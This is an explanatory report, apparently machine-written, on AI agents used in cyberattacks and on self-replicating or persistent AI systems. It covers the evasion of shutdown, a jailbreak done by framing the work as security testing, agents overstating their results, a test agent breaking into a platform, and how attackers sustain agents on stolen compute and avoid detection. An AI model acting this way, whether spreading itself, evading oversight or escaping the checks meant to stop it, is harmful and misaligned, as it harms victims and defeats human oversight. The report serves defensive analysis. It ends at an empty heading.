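# Weaponised and self-sustaining AI systems: the evidence, and what it means for stopping them after deployment

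## What it means for an AI system to be weaponised, self-sustaining and persistent

People have used general-purpose AI models, the kind that answer questions and write software, for fraud, theft and espionage. Some of the systems they build with these models now run for long stretches without a person choosing each step. Sometimes a harmful system like this can be stopped simply by the operator logging off or a company closing an account. A system that had its own copy of a model, on machines whose owners did not know it was there, would be much harder to stop, because somebody would first have to find it.

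The concern that an AI system might keep itself running dates back to at least 2023, when the testing group METR tested GPT-4 and Claude on some of the tasks this would require. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the models could navigate websites to get computing power and could set up basic servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct class of threat. Anthropic and OpenAI had both listed this ability in their safety policies as one that called for safeguards, but have since given it less weight.

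Weapons that armies build for their own use are a separate subject with its own literature, which *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises for focusing mostly on physical weapons.

### The parts of a running system

The models are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it. Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". Anyone who has the file can run the model, but the file does nothing until someone does. Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes computing power for as long as it goes on, and a large model needs specialised chips. Ordinary malware may be only a few megabytes and runs on almost any computer, whereas the weights of one open model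 in the experiments by Air and colleagues came to about 119 gigabytes.

On its own, a model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to software called a harness, which runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text that names the next action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and sends the goal and updated record back to the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as the whole software system, with one or more models inside it, that acts within some environment.

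*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) divides an agent into a model, which supplies inference and planning, and a harness, which supplies the instructions, memory, tools, passwords, permissions and the loop itself. This division matters for limiting damage because a model trained to behave maliciously may do nothing in a harness that gives it no authority, while an ordinary model can cause serious harm in a harness that gives it too much. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, however capable its model, unless it first gains use of someone else's permissions.

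### Three properties that come apart

An AI system is weaponised when people use it for a harmful purpose that its makers did not build it for. It is self-sustaining when it can obtain the computing power, access or money it needs to keep running. It is persistent when it keeps running after the person who started it has stopped directing it or wants it stopped. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

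WormGPT and its imitators, chatbots that criminals rent by subscription, are weaponised but hardly self-sustaining or persistent. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, a guide by the security vendor Intezer, describes them as modified open-weight models, which anyone can download, or as wrappers around commercial models whose safeguards someone has bypassed. They are useful for writing phishing messages, which the fraudster requests, reads and sends himself, but much less useful for long unattended work.

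Malware that queries a language model while it runs is a less obvious case. It can generate new attack code on a victim's machine with no operator present, but it often depends on someone else's model. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro reported in *LABScon25 Replay*, a 2025 conference talk, that much of this malware carries its prompts and its access keys for that model in the program itself. This makes it easier to find. It also makes it fragile because the provider can revoke the key, as Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* pointed out.

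A trading agent that buys and sells shares for its owner and pays for its own server out of the profits is self-sustaining but harms nobody. It is not persistent in the relevant sense while its owner can switch it off and has no wish to, but it becomes persistent if the owner dies and the profits keep covering the bill. An office agent that an employee set up and forgot persists for months without sustaining itself, because the employer keeps paying for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more serious version, in which agents copy themselves and instances that an organisation believes it has decommissioned keep running as a "shadow population" that no one oversees.

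A system can also be both harmful and self-sustaining. The experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* attacked machines and ran on stolen computing power, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

Security specialists use the word "persistence" more narrowly, to mean a program's foothold on one machine. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-copying, grades it in levels. At the bottom, the program ends when the process that launched it ends. Higher levels progress from a hidden background process to a scheduled task that relaunches the program at intervals, then to deeper integration with the operating system. At the top, the program changes the system's core or the layers beneath it, down to the hardware.

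A foothold like this lets a program survive a restart, but it doesn't help an agent whose model provider has closed the account. An agent can also keep running after its owner wants it stopped without any such technique, on a cloud server that somebody rented openly and still pays for. Raizada and colleagues regard the ability to acquire computing power, and the money for it, as central to the higher levels, but they left it out of their tests because finance and procurement are hard to simulate.

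### How much a person still does

The right way to stop a system depends partly on what its operator still contributes. There are roughly four degrees of involvement:

1. A person approves each step. The agent proposes an action and waits.
2. A person sets each target. The agent works out the steps, carries them out and waits for another target.
3. A person only starts the system, which then finds its own targets and tasks.
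4. Nobody directs the system any longer, because whoever started it has walked away, lost control of it or gone to prison.

If a person approves an AI system's steps or sets its targets, defenders can stop it by arresting that person or otherwise cutting off their access. The system may finish its current task, but then it sits idle. If a person only started the system, arresting them may not stop it, though they may still have a password or a list of servers that could help defenders. Once nobody directs the system, there may be no one to arrest or bargain with, and defenders can act only on the system itself and the computers it runs on.

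Feng and colleagues grade agents in a similar way, by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their scale is meant for designers and assumes every agent has a user, so it doesn't cover abandoned or runaway systems. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, which still applies to such systems. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. The fact that an attack ran unsupervised for a week is therefore weak evidence of how capable the model was.

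*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators might detect an AI system outside human control, excludes systems that human attackers direct. The distinction is sound, but a victim may not be able to tell which kind of system is responsible, because the intrusion can look the same whether or not a human is still directing the system.

### What a system needs, and who could withhold it

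A running system depends on the same few things at every degree of involvement, and somebody could, in principle, cut off each of them.

| What the system needs | What it is for | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Every decision the agent makes | The company that hosts the model; for downloaded weights, only whoever controls the machine that holds the copy |
| Computing power | Inference, all the time the system works | The cloud company that rents out the machine, or the owner of a hijacked one |
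| Network access | Reaching targets, tools and any model hosted elsewhere | Internet providers, hosting companies, the administrators of the network it sits on |
| Money, or theft in its place | Paying for everything above | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges; the victim whose account pays the bill |
| Avoiding removal | Staying in place once someone objects | Security teams, machine owners and police, if they can find it |

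Losing any of the four supplies stops a given copy unless it has a substitute, and these substitutes account for most of the difficulty in stopping a system. One cloud company can shut down a system that runs on a single rented server, but a system with funds and accounts in several places can move. The people in the right-hand column also need to know that the system is using what they supply. A cloud company may see only a customer who pays on time, and the owner of a hijacked machine may not notice anything until the electricity bill goes up.

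Self-replication makes an AI system harder to stop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself, including the weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. Many experiments also count an agent that sets up a working copy of another model. Air and colleagues, whose agents at Palisade Research copied open models onto deliberately vulnerable machines, conclude that a system that spreads this way has no single off switch, so defenders must disable every copy.

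### Hosted and open-weight models

Of all these suppliers, the company that made the model has the most power if it has kept the weights to itself and almost none if it has published them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of arrangements. At one end are models nobody outside the company can use. In the middle are models that people can use only in an app or by sending requests from their own software, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. Towards the other end are open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, which people download and run on their own computers.

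The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model, although the case involved no runaway system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on June 12 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which obliged the company to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored access on July 1. On the evening of the suspension, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The script received a reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and an error at 6:59. Any agent that relied on Fable 5 alone would have failed just as abruptly. However, the error message recommended another Anthropic model, and an agent's owner can often make that switch.

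A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit how fast people use it, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and observes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that if a hazard comes to light after release, the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it, while the developer of an open model can only publish a fix and hope that people install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of weights one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

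Downloaded weights still need a computer to run on, so cloud companies and machine owners can stop a model when its developer no longer can. The largest open models take substantial hardware and skill to run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That barrier is lower for smaller models. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the hardware costs $5 to $8 an hour for the largest open model they tested, and $1 to $2 for two smaller ones that also copied themselves.

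It is disputed whether open release makes people more likely to lose control of an AI system. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, releases open models itself, so it has a stake in the answer. A rogue system built on a closed frontier model would have to steal or recreate its own weights before it could run anywhere else, as Air and colleagues point out, whereas an agent built on an open model can download them. This makes an open-weight system easier to keep running once it has escaped human control, but it isn't evidence that the system is more likely to escape in the first place.

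### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether a system can do something when told to, and propensity is whether it does so unasked. An experiment in which an agent copies itself on instruction shows that it can, but reveals little about what it would do if left alone. Air and colleagues say they measured only capability. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which measured a rise in self-replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but reported no spontaneous attempts.

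How reassuring that is depends on who operates the system. A criminal can tell an agent to spread, and its propensity then hardly matters as long as it does not refuse. To escape a well-meaning operator by copying itself, a system would also need the propensity or something with the same effect, and an ordinary instruction might be enough. In one scenario, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tasks agents with keeping a service's workload balanced while an automated process periodically shrinks the service to reclaim resources. Copying itself then helps the agent do what its operator asked, and whether the copying counts as unasked depends on how broadly one interprets the request.

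## Attacks in which criminals and spies let AI agents do the work

Most break-ins follow a similar course. The attacker looks for a weak point, gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password, collects more passwords, moves on to other machines, and then copies, locks or destroys data. At first, criminals used AI models mainly for help with single stages, such as writing a phishing message. Since 2025, AI developers, security companies and police have described attacks in which agents carried out several stages in a row. These agents did what they were told, unlike the OpenAI test agent that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. But "autonomous" refers to quite different arrangements in different accounts, and the evidence often covers only part of the attack.

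### Two campaigns run with Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes an early case in which a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent surveyed networks, collected passwords and helped the attacker break in. It also chose which data to take, went through the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid, but encrypted nothing. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

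Claude made decisions here that a criminal would once have made, including how much ransom to demand. But the attacker still ran the campaign and had given Claude a file of standing instructions on how to work. On the scale of human involvement, this is the level where a person sets each target and the agent works out the steps.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation and disclosed it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the operation to a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Its operators chose the targets and built a harness that split each attack into small tasks for Claude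 Code. They got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign to make decisions, such as whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to keep. Anthropic did not explain how it measured the AI's share. Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of control, because whoever decides whether an attack begins and what it steals is in charge of it, even if the AI does most of the work. GTG-1002's human operators therefore did more than set the target, but they did not approve each step.

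The model also invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic hosts the model, so it could read the operators' instructions and Claude's output, which are direct evidence of how the operators and Claude divided the work. Its account data is much weaker evidence of who the operators were, and the link to the Chinese state is an inference. The data is also uncertain evidence of what happened on the victims' networks, because part of it is the output of a model that overstated its successes. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases. This stopped the attackers from using Claude through those accounts, but it could not stop them from switching to another company's model or an open-weight one.

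### A six-hour theft and the JadePuffer ransomware

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and carry out the theft of thousands of third parties' passwords and access keys in less than six hours. The agents searched for vulnerable systems and fixed their own faults.

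The attacker had to get into the cloud systems and supply the instructions, which ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes as ready-made playbooks. The agents then found victims by scanning. This attack comes closer than either of Anthropic's cases to a system that a person only has to start, although the playbooks determined much of what the agents would do.

On July 1, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs the attack from code that Sysdig captured on the first machine the agent entered, an internet-facing server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications.

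The agent got into that server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and keys, copied its database and explored the systems around it. It also left a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes. From the compromised server, it attacked its real target, a company's production database server. It took over a service that stored settings for the company's software, encrypted all 1,342 settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

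The extortion was badly done. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, though it also belongs to a working wallet. Clark could not tell whether the operator owned the address or the model had reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

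According to a comment in the agent's code, the agent had backed up the data before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The evidence for data loss is therefore much stronger than the evidence for theft.

According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark clarified that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, and that the model had done the rest. Sysdig was more cautious about the credentials in its write-up, reporting that the agent arrived with the database's administrator password but that the company did not know where the password came from.

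Sysdig thought a model had done the rest, for several reasons. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code in a short time, many with comments explaining the reason for each step. People rarely add such comments to code they will use once. The agent also acted on a passage of ordinary prose planted on the target, which a scanning program would have ignored. When a login failed, the agent sent a 15-line fix for the underlying fault 31 seconds later, and the login then worked.

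Hardly anyone could diagnose such a fault and write the fix in half a minute, so the timing is good evidence that a model wrote the code. It is weaker evidence that nobody was supervising, because a person could have watched the model work or approved its suggestions with a keystroke, and Sysdig never saw the instructions the operator had given the agent.

### ARTEX and other ready-made harnesses

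GTG-1002 had to build its own harness, but by the summer of 2026 attackers could download one. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used it against real victims by August at the latest. The FBI issued an alert about it on November 13.

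An ARTEX user types an objective in plain language, and agents turn it into commands and run them. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes this as requiring minimal human input. A person still sets each target but can set many at once. The FBI said some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours.

ARTEX is a harness with no model of its own, but it can connect to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others. The FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found that they mostly used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which are capable and cheap and rarely refuse requests described as penetration testing. If a provider closes an attacker's account, the attacker can therefore switch to another model. The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8 after reports of abuse, saying that it was only for authorised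 testing, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition stayed in circulation, because a harness, like a set of model weights, cannot be recalled once people have downloaded it.

The harm is easier to document for ARTEX than for the other cases, because several organisations investigated attacks that used it. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* brings together four of them:

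- In October, attackers went through ConnectWise, a supplier of software to IT service firms, to reach its customers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China.
- A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX together with Claude Code agents against three large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.
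- Vapor Panda, which the security company CrowdStrike describes as a Chinese espionage group, used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries.

Some reported figures are larger than the evidence supports. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments. News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying "attempted authentication", so the figure counts environments that the attackers tried to enter. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they did enter, or about one in fourteen.

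Accounts of Vapor Panda disagree even more. iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both could be right if "targets" means something smaller than an organisation, such as individual systems. Neither account settles this, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

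Attackers can also use other harnesses. Ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report, describes how four of them work. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, Google has confirmed the use of two, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets.

| Harness | How it works | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| CAIRN | Agents coordinate through a shared board and a decision cycle of military origin | Activity against an aerospace organisation in the United States |
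| PentAGI | Lowers the skill needed, so that inexperienced people can run attacks | One actor used a customised version to probe many Asian organisations from August to early October 2026 |
| CyberStrikeAI | A central console connects models to more than 100 existing hacking tools | Attackers have used or tested it, with no target named |
| HexStrike AI | More than 12 sub-agents operate about 150 tools in parallel | Attackers have used or tested it, with no target named |

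CloudSEK, another security company, found an operator with a similar setup who sent the agents their tasks over Telegram. The agents worked unattended and sent back stolen passwords, the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and the proceeds of cryptocurrency mining. The operator had left an entire home directory open to the internet, including transcripts of the agents' sessions. Such transcripts are about the best evidence of autonomy an outsider can get, because they record both what the person asked for and what the agents did next. This case can be placed clearly on the scale because the transcripts show that the operator assigned the tasks and the agents carried them out on their own.

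### exploit_agent

On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a system that needed less direction than these. Google's analysts had found an unprotected server holding a set of agents that the operators called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that the system took advantage of security updates, which fix a flaw but also show anyone who compares the old code with the new where the flaw was. The system made this comparison for popular web applications, looked for the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack on it.

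Attackers have long studied updates by hand to find the flaws they fix, and this works only against systems whose owners have not yet installed the update. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* stresses this difference from a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before any fix exists. Automation removes the wait for a skilled person to study each update, so owners have less time to install it.

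Google wrote that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, extended this to every stage of the intrusion, but Google's statement covers only the steps from the update to the attempted break-in. The server also held scripts for later steps, such as exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and removing rival attackers' tools. Their presence does not show whether an agent or a person ran them.

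The server is direct evidence that someone built the system and connected it to several models, some hosted by AI companies and some running locally. It also held data stolen from real victims, many of them apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. NDTV points out that Google did not establish that any of the stolen data came from an attack written by exploit_agent, and that Google gave no number of victims. The configuration file labelled the system a "pilot". Its comments were in Russian, so Google described the operators as Russian-speaking, but it did not name a group or a state.

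If exploit_agent worked as its code suggests, a person only had to start that part of the attack. Someone still had to choose the models and supply the access keys, and the cluster of French victims suggests that someone also chose where to attack. The mix of models would make the attack harder to stop than GTG-1002, because the local models would keep running if a company closed the operators' account.

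Google expects attacks to become more autonomous than this one. In September it wrote that it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* says that Google, in its November report, still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. Sysdig had already announced an end-to-end case in July. The companies evidently define autonomy differently, so a claim of "the first autonomous attack" means little without a list of what people still did.

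### A platform for 100,000 fake accounts

The same Google report describes a contractor who was building a platform to run more than 100,000 fake accounts through "phone farms", large banks of phones operated remotely. On each account, language models would imitate a new user's ordinary scrolling and browsing for a while before the account started to spread campaign messages. The contractor planned to sell the platform to its own government and to foreign clients. In August 2026, Google also investigated another platform, built to automate whole campaigns on regional politics in Europe and the Middle East. It prompted models to produce text and pictures that would pass as the work of ordinary people.

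The evidence in this case is mostly prompts, which show what the contractor wanted but reveal little about what it achieved. The 100,000 accounts are the planned capacity of a platform that Help Net Security describes as still under construction. Nothing in the published description indicates that the platform had reached that size or changed anyone's mind. Once it was finished, people would presumably choose the message and the audience, and the agents would run the accounts day to day.

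Stopping such a platform would also be a different problem from stopping a hacking agent. Companies could remove the accounts one at a time, but each is cheap and the operator could keep running the platform after losing most of them. The operator has fewer sources of phones and model access, and these are harder to replace.

### Thin evidence, old methods and noisy tools

Sceptics object that outsiders can check little of this. When Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that it made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic had not released the technical traces, such as network addresses, that security teams normally use to look for the same attacker on their own systems. Brandefense (2026) points out that the account of JadePuffer rests on a single company's report, which no government agency or other independent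 authority has confirmed. Many of the companies making these claims also sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, for example, also promotes the company's AI defence product.

This criticism applies much more to some cases than others. Sysdig published code, timestamps and network addresses, which other specialists can examine even though they cannot see the victim's machine. The evidence on ARTEX includes the FBI's alert, a South Korean police investigation that led to arrests, and separate findings from Microsoft, Huntress and CrowdStrike. Amazon's decoy machines, which it puts online to attract attackers, recorded ARTEX agents at work between October 3 and November 5, according to The Vanguard USA. One of the campaigns they recorded targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used live deepfakes to pass identity checks. With so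 many observers, it is hard to doubt that criminals and spies run agents against real targets. It is much less certain how little those people do during an attack, because the public mostly has to rely on one company's word in each case.

The investigators agree that the techniques are not new either. Clark said that none of JadePuffer's methods were novel or sophisticated. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) also urged readers not to exaggerate JadePuffer's importance.

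Old methods are enough when so many systems have old flaws. An attacker working by hand will skip an obscure supplier portal because it isn't worth the time, but an agent can try it at almost no cost, particularly if it runs on stolen access to a model. The FBI found ARTEX especially effective against neglected systems of this kind. The reliance on old flaws also helps defenders, since installing updates and changing default passwords would have blocked much of what these agents did.

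It is less clear whether agents can replace skill. The FBI believes that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Arete, a company that responds to security incidents, concluded from a separate campaign against a common brand of firewall that AI makes attackers more efficient but does not substitute for technical ability. The published cases are not enough to tell which is right, because investigators seldom know how skilled an operator was to begin with. GTG-1002 plainly had skilled people. JadePuffer's lost encryption key suggests that its operator either did not check the agent's work or could not have judged it.

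The tools are also noisy and unreliable. Google observed that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces in code that defenders can recognise. TechRadar notes that Google therefore expects spies who depend on secrecy to use these systems selectively. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found that agents used standard tools and left distinct traces in the campaigns they tracked for the security company Palo Alto Networks. The tools also still invent details. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online. Most were probably written by AI, and most were useless.

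But noise only helps defenders who have time to respond to it. If an agent sets off an alarm in the first hour and has administrator access by the third hour, the alarm is of little use to a security team that meets the next morning. Even the useless PHP programs took up defenders' time, because someone had to test each one. Google also expects the tools to become quieter as the models improve, which is plausible but still a forecast.

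### What case reports cannot show

No one knows how common these attacks are. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* notes that the FBI gave no total for the organisations breached with ARTEX. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November, but some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count misses panels that are properly secured. Hultquist's statement that "we can assume" all attackers now use AI in some capacity is an assumption, and it covers attackers who use AI only to polish an email as well as those who run fleets of agents.

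General statistics on hacking don't show how much of it involves AI. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well explain part of that rise, but the count includes zero-days exploited without AI. It is also hard to tell whether a single attack used AI. A campaign against PaperCut, a widely used print server, began four days after its flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations, and investigators thought that the attacker had "likely" used AI to build it. Such speed and scale may point to AI, but ordinary scripts can also produce them.

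The known cases also became public in a few particular ways. Anthropic found its two because the attackers used a model that it hosts and monitors, and Google caught one Chinese-linked group using Gemini to design an attack framework that the group was still trying to build. Sysdig and Amazon recorded agents that reached machines the two companies were monitoring. exploit_agent, CloudSEK's operator and a third system came to light because someone left a server open. Shortly after Google detected the third system, it became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys.

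A careful attacker could avoid most of these routes to detection by running an open-weight model on a secured server and stripping the chatty comments from its code. The victim might then see only a quick, fairly ordinary break-in, with no sign of an agent. The published record therefore probably over-represents careless operators and noisy tools, so it is weak evidence that agents are usually easy to catch.

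In every published case, an operator was still supplying tasks, access keys or servers, or at least collecting the results. No case involves a system that nobody directs any longer, partly because investigators set out to identify an attacker and tend to stop watching once an intrusion is over. JadePuffer's scheduled task, for example, would have kept contacting its server every half hour for as long as the infected machine stayed up, even if no operator was responding.

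## How attackers' agents run on stolen computing power and model access

An agent costs money for as long as it runs. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The security firm Zenity Labs points out that every request from the harness repeats the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the conversation so far. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware pay for chips and electricity instead.

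Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a theft in which an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the victim owing nearly $1 million, or a little under $2 per request. At that rate, an agent that took 100,000 steps would cost almost $200,000 to run. A cheaper model would cut this cost substantially, but an attacker using stolen access pays none of it because the victim is billed.

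Security specialists use the term LLMjacking for using someone else's AI model or paid account without permission, at the owner's expense. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, dates the term to May 2024, when his company, Sysdig, estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. Google's Mandiant unit has since seen more than twice that. Theft also protects the attacker, because any account the provider bans belongs to the victim.

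### Open servers, leaked keys and hijacked cloud accounts

The easiest model access to steal is a server left open to the internet. Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that requires no password. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can make it reachable from the internet by changing one setting. An attacker can then connect a harness to the server without exploiting a software flaw. Some companies also leave open the gateways that pass their employees' requests to paid models. Techzine reports that attempts to exploit an exposed AI server begin within hours of it appearing in internet scan results.

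Programs that use paid accounts send an access key, a string of characters, with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Developers sometimes accidentally publish these keys with their code, and attackers collect them. According to SecurityBrief US, some password-stealing malware now also searches the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in plain text.

A hijacked cloud account is more useful to an intruder than either, because the intruder can order services the owner never had. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that had been off. Some intruders also created extra accounts for themselves, including one disguised as a tool for reducing bills, so cancelling the first stolen password would not have shut them out.

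ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes an intruder who built a complete AI system inside a victim's cloud account. The intruder switched on Google's AI service for businesses, installed agent software, opened it to the internet and requested a larger quota of graphics processors, the chips that run large models. Several large machines then ran at the victim's expense. An intruder with this much access does not need an AI company, because the processors could run an open-weight model. The victim or the cloud company could still shut the whole system down at once.

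### How many servers are open

The most widely quoted figure for open servers is 175,000, from a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet. The Hacker News (2026) reported the study in January. Just over 30 percent of the servers were in China.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports a cumulative total of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days, 36 percent of which were seen only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. About 5,000 were both capable and dependable, and were available 87 percent of the time on average. In a separate count, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 10,600 exposed servers, of which 1,500 answered a test question. An attacker who wants a dependable model can therefore probably choose among thousands of servers, which is plenty for one agent but far fewer than the total of 175,108.

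Most of these servers also run fairly small models, compressed to fit ordinary hardware. These models can write phishing messages or sort stolen files, but they are much worse than the best hosted models at planning a long attack.

No single company could shut down all these servers, because they are scattered across cloud companies, small hosting firms and home connections. SentinelOne could not classify the networks hosting nearly a fifth of them. Attackers are looking for these servers. GreyNoise, which monitors malicious internet traffic, recorded 91,403 attack sessions against its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026.

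### The resale market

Much of the stolen access ends up for sale. Google found that some groups specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Help Net Security reports prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

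Resale helps explain the size of the bills. Mandiant found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before victims cut off access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a May 2026 case in which a hijacked account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Many appeared to come from a reseller's customers.

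Those customers may only want cheap help with programming, so the bills are poor evidence of how many attack agents run on stolen access. The bills do show that large thefts tend to be short. A botnet, a large network of hijacked devices, made millions of requests with leaked credentials but lost access after about 24 hours. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys. An agent that makes a few hundred requests a day on someone's open server is much harder to notice. Clark points out that the owner would see only a busier machine and an open connection.

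The market also makes losing a key less of a setback, because an operator can buy more access for the price of a subscription. That access may be getting more expensive, since Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026 as demand rose sharply.

### Attack tools caught using decoy servers

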